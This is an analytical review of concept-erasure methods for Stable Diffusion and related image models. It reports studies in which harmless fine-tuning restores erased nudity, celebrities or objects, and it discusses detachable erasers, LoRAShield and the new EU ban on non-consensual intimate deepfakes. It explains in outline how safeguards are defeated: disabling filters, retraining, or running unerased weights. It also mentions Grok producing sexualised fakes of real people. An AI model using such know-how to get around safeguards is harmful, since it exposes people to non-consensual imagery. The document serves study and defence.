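Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the erased models for another 1,000 steps on images of the same general kind as the target but never of the target itself. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and trained on 250 images of ten others, including Amy Winehouse and George Takei. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained on images of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. In a third, they erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment and trained on images for I2P prompts that Q16 had never flagged.

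Suriyakumar and colleagues used a LoRA for the further training of every method except UCE. A LoRA had not restored any of the erased content after UCE, so they fine-tuned all of that model's weights instead. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased content before and after this training.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
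| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD's erasure almost disappeared in the first two tests. MACE, which fuses its LoRAs into the weights, lost about a third of its celebrity erasure but none of its object erasure. The paper nevertheless describes modest resurgence for MACE in every test. Some small changes mean little because the original erasure had failed. For example, 64.9% of UCE's images still contained unsafe content before any further training.

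A small amount of fine-tuning can partly restore erased concepts. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 1,000 LoRA steps on 50 images led to 16% resurgence, as measured by the GIPHY detector. With 250 images, 20 steps led to 12% resurgence.

MACE's celebrities and objects may differ because celebrities have more in common with each other than lobsters have with cars. Averaging MACE's celebrity LoRAs had weakened the model's ability to draw famous people in general. If the fused version still weakens that ability somewhat, training on ten other celebrities would restore it and help the erased ones return. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because training on the same pictures of lobsters and roses brought ESD's cars, ships and birds back almost completely.

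UCE's erasure was the most durable. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because its formula directly maps a celebrity's name to a broader term such as "a celebrity". The erasure may also last because UCE does more damage to the model, since in Wójcik and colleagues' test it spoiled most images of the celebrities it should have preserved.

A second study also found UCE fairly durable. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used UCE to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw men and women equally often in six occupations. On a scale where 0.5 means equal numbers, the edit moved the average from 0.77 to 0.55. Further training with four methods then gave averages between 0.49 and 0.61, so most of the correction survived. This is milder than the paper's general conclusion that edits fail to persist, though some occupations shifted more than the averages.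 After LoRA training, the figure for teachers moved from 0.53 to 0.24.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that a prompt for one object could bring back a different, erased one, such as a car in a picture of an airplane. They call this particularly concerning, though it affected at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts.

### Training on Pokémon and everyday photographs

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on images less related to the erased concept than pictures of other celebrities are to an erased celebrity. They used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, either by changing the model's own weights or by training a LoRA, and then trained the model on harmless Pokémon pictures. They used a NudeNet classifier to measure how many of the generated images were unsafe.

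| How ESD erased nudity | Further training | Unsafe images before | Unsafe images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own weights | Model's own weights | 9.20% | 13.6% |
| Model's own weights | LoRA | 9.20% | 8.92% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% | 20.02% |

The LoRA eraser worked better than the other version before the Pokémon training and worse after it. It still had a large effect, since the unerased model produced 73.58% unsafe images. Kim and colleagues suggest that a LoRA eraser fails more easily because it removes the concept more aggressively. The table can't confirm this, because it doesn't include a LoRA eraser followed by training of the model's own weights, and because the LoRAs used a learning rate ten times higher. In another test in the paper, with a different mix of prompts, the LoRA eraser still worked better after Pokémon training, with exposed body parts in 12.0% of images compared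 with 17.8% for the other version.

The model began producing unsafe images again before it had learned to draw Pokémon. When it was trained on only a few images, the number of unsafe outputs rose early, then levelled off or fell as the model overfitted. The number kept rising for longer when there were hundreds of training images. Someone who trains on a handful of pictures and stops as soon as the results look good could therefore stop near the point where the model produces the most unsafe outputs.

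The effect may also occur in models that aren't known to have had concepts erased. Flux Dev rarely produces signatures, even when prompted for a signed portrait. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on unsigned Pokémon pictures, the share of signed portraits rose from 3% to 25%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the return of something the developer, Black Forest Labs, had suppressed. That is plausible, but the company hasn't published how it trained the model to avoid unwanted content.

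In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained the erased models on everyday photographs from COCO, either with a LoRA, by changing only the cross-attention layers, or by changing the whole image network. They then scored how well each model still avoided harmful content, with higher scores meaning greater robustness. RECE builds on UCE, and AdvUnlearn trains a model to resist hostile prompts.

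| Method | After LoRA training | After cross-attention training | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| ESD | 0.950 | 0.657 | 0.684 |
| UCE | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.942 |
| MACE | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.657 |
| SPM | 0.571 | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.159 |

These scores are safer to read as a ranking than as amounts. Under the printed formula, 0.5 means no change and a higher score means the model became safer. But SalUn, another of the eleven, scored 1.000 after LoRA training, and its safety score before training was already 0.998. If both figures come from the same prompts, SalUn could score at most 0.55 under that formula, so the scores must have been calculated differently.

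Most methods did at least as well after LoRA training as after full training. SPM did worse after LoRA training, even though it was the shortest of the three. Since an SPM is a small LoRA, this fits Kim and colleagues' finding that LoRA erasers are vulnerable to LoRA training. But AdvUnlearn, which isn't an adapter, showed the same pattern.

ESD probably did so well here, after failing the celebrity test, because of the choice of training images. Its erasure also survived when Kim and colleagues erased nudity from the model's own weights and then trained a LoRA on Pokémon pictures. Both sets of images are further from the erased concept than one celebrity is from another. Alam and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained the whole network on specialised images. SPM scored 0.439 after training on art, which often shows human figures, and 0.769 after training on medical images.

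The language of the captions also matters. When Alam and colleagues used the same kind of everyday photographs with translated captions, SPM's score fell from 0.684 to 0.241 for Arabic and 0.209 for Hindi. Stable Diffusion's text encoder handles mainly English, so the image network may have had to change more to use these captions.

Users who check only image quality may not notice any of this, because the pictures usually improve after the further training. SPM's FID for ordinary images fell by 7.7 points, and its CLIP score rose slightly.

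All these tests concern accidental resurgence. Li and colleagues found that erasure methods also differ widely in how well they resist deliberate attempts to restore a concept.

### How a new adapter learns to cancel the eraser

Kim and colleagues think that an adapter trained with the eraser attached partly learns to undo the eraser. For example, if a weight were 0.30 in the original model, the eraser lowered it by 0.08, and the best value for drawing Pokémon were 0.32, the adapter would have to add 0.10, and 0.08 of that would cancel the eraser's change.

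With the eraser attached, training starts at 0.22, so the new adapter has to add 0.10 to reach 0.32. Of that, 0.02 is for the Pokémon style and 0.08 cancels the eraser. If training starts from the original model, the adapter needs to add only 0.02.

| What is loaded on the original model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Eraser | 0.22 |
| Eraser and an adapter trained with it attached | 0.32 |
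| Eraser and an adapter trained without it | 0.24 |
| Adapter trained with the eraser attached, used alone | 0.40 |
| The same adapter alone, at strength −1 | 0.20 |

The last two rows correspond to experiments in the paper. In one, Kim and colleagues used five photographs of sneakers to train an adapter with the eraser attached. When they loaded it on the original model without the eraser, 62% of the images for a test prompt were harmful, compared with 32% for an adapter trained without the eraser. Both adapters were trained on the same photographs, so the photographs can't explain the difference.

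In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues gave a Pokémon adapter a negative strength. It suppressed some nudity even with a prompt for nudity, as expected if the adapter contained the eraser's inverse. This evidence is weaker because it consists of sample images for one prompt. There is also no comparison with an adapter trained without the eraser, which might suppress nudity at a negative strength for some other reason. They are rightly cautious, writing that the adapter "may have acquired the inverse".

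Fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures can weaken the erasure of nudity because erasers also change predictions for harmless images. If such a change makes the model worse at predicting the noise in a Pokémon picture, training will reduce that change. Weights that don't matter for Pokémon keep the values the eraser gave them, which may be why resurgence is often only partial. If this explanation is right, resurgence should also be stronger when the new pictures resemble the target more closely. Kim and colleagues found this with a third set of images, from the illustration site Danbooru. The images contained no nudity, but some were suggestive, and training on them brought back more nudity than training on Pokémon did.

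Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a more formal explanation, in which the noise prediction is simply a matrix W times the noisy image

z = a · x₀ + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

where x₀ is a training image and ε the noise. They treat a concept as erased if W predicts no noise along the concept's direction. They conclude that training on new images must cause some resurgence if the directions in which it changes the model overlap with that concept.

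The calculation doesn't support such a specific conclusion. In the erased direction, the gradient of the training error is −2b whatever the images show, because the noise lies in every direction. Training therefore moves the prediction away from zero with or without an overlap. This doesn't necessarily bring the concept back, because if the new images contain nothing in that direction, the best prediction treats everything there as noise and the sampler removes it. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the linear case, and Kim and colleagues' explanation seems to fit the experimental results better.

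### Modular LoRA: detach the eraser before training

If the new adapter learns to cancel the eraser because the eraser is there during training, the obvious remedy is to remove it first. Kim and colleagues call this Modular LoRA:

1. Train the eraser as a LoRA on the original model.
2. Detach it and train the new adapter on the original model.
3. Attach both to generate images, so that each layer uses W₀ + ΔW_eraser + ΔW_new.

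The tests used ESD and SDD, which trains the model to respond to the target's name as if the prompt were empty. The new adapters were trained on pictures of Pokémon, pictures from the manga series Naruto, or pictures from the image site Danbooru. The table gives the average percentage of images with exposed body parts for four sets of prompts, some of which ask for nudity directly.

| Set-up | Before new training | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
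|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD in the model's own weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD LoRA, attached during training | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD LoRA, detached during training | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD LoRA, attached during training | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD LoRA, detached during training | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Detaching the eraser during training prevents most of the resurgence. The difference is largest for SDD after training on Danbooru, where 38.5% of images had exposed body parts with the eraser attached and 2.3% with it detached.

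Detaching the eraser during fine-tuning can't make up for weak erasure. When Kim and colleagues used ESD to erase a broader range of harmful content, Q16 still flagged 41.4% of images as inappropriate before any further training. Afterwards, the average rose to 66.6% if the eraser had been attached during training, but only to 48.7% if it had been detached.

For Van Gogh's style, the CLIP score rose from 0.171 to 0.199 with the eraser attached and fell to 0.165 with it detached. Kim and colleagues point out that the new cartoon style also lowers the score, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean better erasure.

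The new adapter still learned its own subject. In a test with DreamBooth, which teaches a model one subject from a few photographs, similarity to the real subject was 0.735 with Modular LoRA and 0.731 with ordinary full training.

A detachable eraser is an advantage here because someone who has the original model and a separate eraser file can follow the three steps without special tools. This isn't possible for someone who has only a checkpoint with the eraser fused into it. A provider that kept the original weights could still train the new adapter on them and then load it on the fused checkpoint. For a single eraser, the combined weights would be the same. This might also work for a checkpoint made with MACE, though Kim and colleagues don't test it.

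Modular LoRA suits a company that trains adapters for its customers, because the company can reattach the eraser itself after training. Kim and colleagues call it an intermediate solution and don't claim that it protects an open model against malicious users. Their main tests use only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of cartoon-style pictures. Photographs of people, which many users want to train on, may be harder because they have more in common with the nudity that the eraser removes.

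### Erasers beside style and character LoRAs

Many users just download a LoRA for a style or character. If its developer trained it on a base model without an eraser, loading it beside an eraser gives the same sum of weights as Modular LoRA. The rows for detached erasers therefore also show how well an eraser works beside an ordinary style LoRA. Exposed body parts appeared in 2.5% to 8.5% of images with ESD and 1.5% to 2.3% with SDD, compared with about half for the same styles without an eraser.

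The style LoRA still affected the results. The Danbooru LoRA raised ESD's figure from 4.5% to 8.5% but lowered SDD's from 3.7% to 2.3%. The same style can weaken one eraser and leave another intact, so a good result for one eraser and one LoRA is weak evidence for other pairs.

Erasure is harder to maintain when another LoRA was trained on the target. If one LoRA removes Mickey Mouse and another teaches the model to draw him, their updates oppose each other, and the result depends on the strength of each. As with fine-tunes that learned the target, an eraser trained on the name "Mickey" may also have no effect if the character's LoRA uses an invented trigger word.

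Testing this would require generating images over a grid of eraser and character LoRA strengths, with prompts that use either the character's name or the LoRA's trigger word. Counting how often Mickey appears would show whether the eraser still works. Repeating the test with a LoRA for an unrelated character would show whether the eraser damages something the user is entitled to draw.

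## What a removable eraser protects when users choose what to load

A company that uses Modular LoRA can reattach the eraser for its customers, but people who generate images at home decide what to load. How much that matters depends on whom the eraser is meant to protect. It isn't a problem for someone who wants to keep nudity out of her own pictures, but an illustrator whose style other people imitate gets little protection because those people can leave the eraser out.

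### The claim that erasure holds against the user

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on the styles of artists whom Stable Diffusion users reportedly imitated, such as Kelly McKernan and Tyler Edlin. An artist can protect new pictures by altering them slightly before posting them, so that a model learns the wrong thing from them. But if a model has already learned her style, the artist depends on whoever controls the model to erase it.

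*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* changes the weights because users can switch off anything outside them. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored images it classified as explicit, but the filter was easy to disable because the code and weights were public. The paper's abstract says erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and the introduction calls the altered weights safe to distribute. Elsewhere, the paper says only that erasure is "difficult to circumvent" or that users can't circumvent it easily.

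Only the weaker version of the argument is sound. Hostile prompts can bring erased concepts back, and so can ordinary further training, an effect called resurgence. The argument also compares an erased model with an unerased one that has a filter attached, but leaves out plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already public when the paper appeared and which anyone could keep using.

How easy a filter is to disable is also weak evidence of how many people disable it. If most users leave it on, it still prevents many unwanted pictures, though it won't stop anyone determined to get around it.

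### The case for erasers that come off

Lyu and colleagues designed SPMs for providers whose obligations keep changing. They also suggest combining SPMs with filters for training data, prompts and generated images, in which case the eraser isn't the only safeguard.

*TRACE* (Carter, 2025) trains one small module per concept, which a developer can either keep removable or merge into the model. The removable version doesn't fit the paper's introduction, which describes erasure as a permanent change that users can't circumvent.

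An eraser merged into the model's weights should produce the same image as one loaded as a separate adapter, given the same prompt and random seed, because merging doesn't change what a layer computes. Testing how well an eraser works therefore can't show whether it should be removable.

Carter's definition of complete erasure has the same limit, because it concerns only what the edited model draws. Let w be the word to erase and u a neutral word such as "object". A prompt with w should give the same range of images as the original model gives when u replaces w. TRACE begins by adding an update to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers:

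ΔW = −W(e_w − e_u)(e_w − e_u)ᵀ / ‖e_w − e_u‖²

Here e_w and e_u are the text vectors of the word w and the neutral word u. The update has rank 1, so it would fit in a LoRA file, and it makes the layer respond to both words in the same way. Carter presents this as a proof of perfect erasure, but the update also changes the response to u. If W is the identity matrix, e_w is (0.6, 0.8) and e_u is (1, 0), the edited layer returns (0.8, 0.4) for both words, while the original layer returned (1, 0) for u. The edited layer therefore doesn't treat w as the original treated u. Even a sound proof would cover only the edited weights, and users may prefer to run others.

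The best argument for a removable eraser is that many uses of erasure are voluntary or temporary, by people who aren't trying to get around it. A school might want to block nudity on its shared computers but allow it for an anatomy course. An adult working alone may also want an eraser most of the time, to avoid nudity they didn't ask for.

Some duties to erase a concept are temporary. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues mentioned an undecided lawsuit by several artists against the makers of Stable Diffusion. A provider facing such a suit could load an eraser for each artist while the case continues and delete the files if it wins. Copyright also expires, and a person who objected to the use of her likeness may later agree to it.

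This is a good case for letting the provider remove an eraser. It doesn't follow that every user should be able to.

### Four ways to deliver an eraser

| Arrangement | Who can remove the eraser | Who would notice | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted service loads it | the provider | the provider, if it keeps testing; users see only the images | people whom users might depict or imitate, and users who want to avoid the content |
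| A sharing platform offers it or edits uploads with it | the platform before publication, and the user if it is a separate file | the platform sees uploads but not images made at home | the person an uploaded file depicts, mainly against casual misuse |
| A released checkpoint has it fused in | nobody with a switch, but users can run the original if it is public | probably nobody | users and companies that want a safer default |
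| A local user loads a file | the user | only the user | the user, and anyone for whom the user sets up the program |

An eraser can do much for the illustrator only on a hosted service, because users there can't leave it out. Even then, it protects her only against that service. Users may still be able to choose other adapters, and a LoRA that teaches the model her style could work against the eraser. A service that lets people load their own LoRAs has to check the eraser and all the loaded LoRAs together.

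The provider can also leave an eraser off by mistake, either by failing to load it after an update or by relying on a selector that misses a paraphrase of the concept. Users who get the resulting image by accident might report it, but those who wanted it have no reason to.

An eraser kept as a local file gives its user the most freedom and other people the least protection. It can still be useful, since a parent who sets up a generator for a child may need nothing stronger. But an actor gains very little from knowing that an eraser for her face exists, because she can't know who loads it.

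### Fusing hides an eraser without making it irreversible

Someone who downloads a checkpoint with an eraser fused in may not know the eraser is there. That suits a company that wants the same behaviour on every computer.

Fusing an eraser into a model's weights does not change other copies of the model. Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.4 still has a checkpoint with every concept in place, and can keep using it to generate the erased concept whether the eraser is released as a separate file or inside a new checkpoint.

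Suppose 100 users of an image generator want pictures of an actor whom the developer has erased. If the original weights are public, all 100 can get the pictures by running the model without the eraser. If the developer erased her before the first release and kept the original weights private, those users would have to teach the model her face again. Perhaps 20 of them know how, and the other 80 would have no way to make the pictures until one of the 20 shared the retrained model.

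Gandikota and colleagues' argument is strongest when a developer erases a concept before first release, because users then have no official original to fall back on. In that case, changing the weights gives far more protection than supplying a separate adapter file. The protection would still be partial, since further training weakened many erasers. The developer also has to erase every unwanted concept before that release. If somebody asks for another erasure a year later, the developer can publish a new checkpoint, but the old one is already public and users can fall back on it.

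Whether an erasure is permanent depends less on how the eraser attaches to the weights than on what else the developer has released. For most models in the erasure literature, users can download the original for free and load it instead of the erased version.

### Erasers that conceal

Lyu and colleagues warn that people could also use erasers to conceal events. For example, a government might order a company to erase a massacre from its image generator. Users would then have a reason to want the concept back, which is an argument against making erasure permanent.

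Successful erasure is hard to spot. Under Carter's definition, a model asked for an erased concept draws what it would have drawn for a neutral word. A user who asks for the massacre might get an ordinary city square, with no message that anything is missing. Carter also writes that a model treated with TRACE will "refuse" to generate the concept, but with an actual refusal the user would know that something had been withheld.

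When the eraser is a separate file, a user can generate the same picture with and without it and compare the two. When it is fused into the checkpoint, the user can still make this comparison if the original checkpoint is public. Users of a hosted service can't, unless another provider offers the same model without the eraser. Hosting, which protects the illustrator most, therefore also makes it easiest to hide changes to the model.

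A provider could reduce this risk by publishing a list of what it has erased. People could then object to an entry without being able to remove the eraser. Naming private individuals who asked for an erasure could draw attention to them, so the provider would need to take care with those entries.

### LoRAShield and the adapters that people share

Erasing a concept from a general model comes too late if the model is already public, but a LoRA that has not yet been uploaded can still be edited. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who trains a LoRA on her own portraits and wants to share it for harmless uses such as personalised photography. Anyone who downloads it could use it to make sexual or defamatory pictures of her. The paper proposes that she tell the platform which concepts to block, and that the platform edit the LoRA before publishing it.

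The platform can edit a LoRA that depicts a particular woman without having her photographs. For each cross-attention layer, the program changes the LoRA's contribution until the response to an unwanted prompt is close to the response intended for a safe one. Squared error is part of how it measures that closeness. Adversarial optimisation and variations in meaning should help the edit work for wordings that the platform didn't list. The edited LoRA should still produce images of her in ordinary scenes.

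Chen and colleagues report that LoRAShield takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of memory per LoRA, compared with about 6,100 seconds and 17.8 GB for ESD. A platform could process 1,000 uploads in under four hours with LoRAShield, but would need 71 days with ESD. The comparison slightly favors LoRAShield, since ESD alters a whole image model, often more than 5 GB, while LoRAShield alters only a LoRA file, typically about 100 MB. Speed still matters, because Civitai has far more LoRAs than base models.

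Chen and colleagues assume that a malicious user controls the protected LoRA and the whole generation process, but has neither the unprotected LoRA nor the training pictures. This is realistic for a private individual's first upload, whereas an eraser for Stable Diffusion cannot rely on the same assumption. It is much less realistic for a celebrity, because photographs of her are widely available and someone else can train an unprotected LoRA on them. To protect celebrities, the platform would need a rule about who may upload a real person's likeness, and staff to enforce it.

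They consider two kinds of misuse: hostile prompts and the loading of other, harmful LoRAs beside the protected one. They exclude further training of the protected file from their threat model because they expect it to ruin the LoRA's ordinary use. That expectation needs testing, because harmless further training weakened many of the erasers in earlier studies, and the pictures often looked better afterwards.

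Chen and colleagues also tested Civitai's own online generator. They report that, with LoRAs shared by other people, it produced images of the kind the platform says it prevents. Their two examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but they confirm that hosting alone doesn't prevent misuse when visitors choose the adapters. Civitai's tests of SPMs for erasing the concept of children address a different danger, since such an eraser wouldn't stop someone from misusing an adult's likeness.

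Civitai's terms prohibit some content, but Chen and colleagues argue that its business model favours a wide choice of models over strict vetting. Removing a LoRA from a platform's catalogue doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded, so checking it before publication is more useful than removing it later.

### What the EU ban requires, and of whom

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to do so, for instance in criminal investigations. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the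 regulation and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The duties differ by role:

- A provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer one for which this is a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the result and allow the provider to correct misuse that it observes or hears about.
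- A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, may not use one for the purpose of making such material. Accidental generation is not a breach.
- Developers may still build the technical capability.

Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II Prohibited AI Practices*, a provider can be someone who gives a system away free, so a hobbyist who publishes a generator under his own name may count as one. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A private user at home therefore seems to fall outside this ban on use, though according to the regulation the same conduct may break other laws, including criminal law.

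The regulation's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and systems for reporting abuse. Concept erasure isn't listed, but the list isn't exhaustive. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification.

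Under that wording, an optional eraser looks like a weak defence for a provider, because users can leave out the file without modifying the system. A hosted service that always loads its eraser is in a better position if it can show that the eraser works. The mixed results for nudity suggest that it should have other safeguards as well. For a released checkpoint, fusing the eraser at least removes the easiest way to run the model without it. When people report getting round a safeguard, the regulation requires the provider's corrective measures to be reasonable for the system, and it names open-source release as a factor.

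It is less clear how the two prohibitions apply to a LoRA file distributed on its own, because they cover "AI systems" and a LoRA does nothing until someone loads it into a generator. The Commission may settle such points in its guidelines. A draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

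The legal boundary also doesn't match any single concept that an eraser could remove. The ban on intimate images applies only if the picture is realistic, shows an identifiable person, exposes intimate parts or depicts sexual activity, and lacks consent:

| Picture | Covered by the ban on intimate images? | Blocked by a nudity eraser? | Blocked by an eraser for the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude of an identifiable adult, no consent | yes | yes | yes |
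| The same picture, with explicit consent | no | yes | yes |
| Nude of nobody in particular | no | yes | no |
| The identifiable adult, fully dressed | no | no | yes |

The table assumes that both erasers work perfectly. Even so, each blocks some lawful pictures along with the prohibited one, and neither can detect from a prompt whether the person has consented. LoRAShield matches the law more closely because it can block nude images of one person while still allowing other nude images and other images of that person. Consent would still have to be established outside the model, and the regulation requires systems intended to make intimate images to have a way to collect and demonstrate it.

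UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a report by Politico, traces the ban to the period when the chatbot Grok briefly allowed sexualised fakes of real people, including pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it probably would not cover a bikini picture. The images also appeared even though Grok was a hosted service, which gave its operator the control that a publisher of open weights lacks.

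National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps from spreading. That law lets the Commission press distributors as well as the apps' providers.

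UA.News reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.
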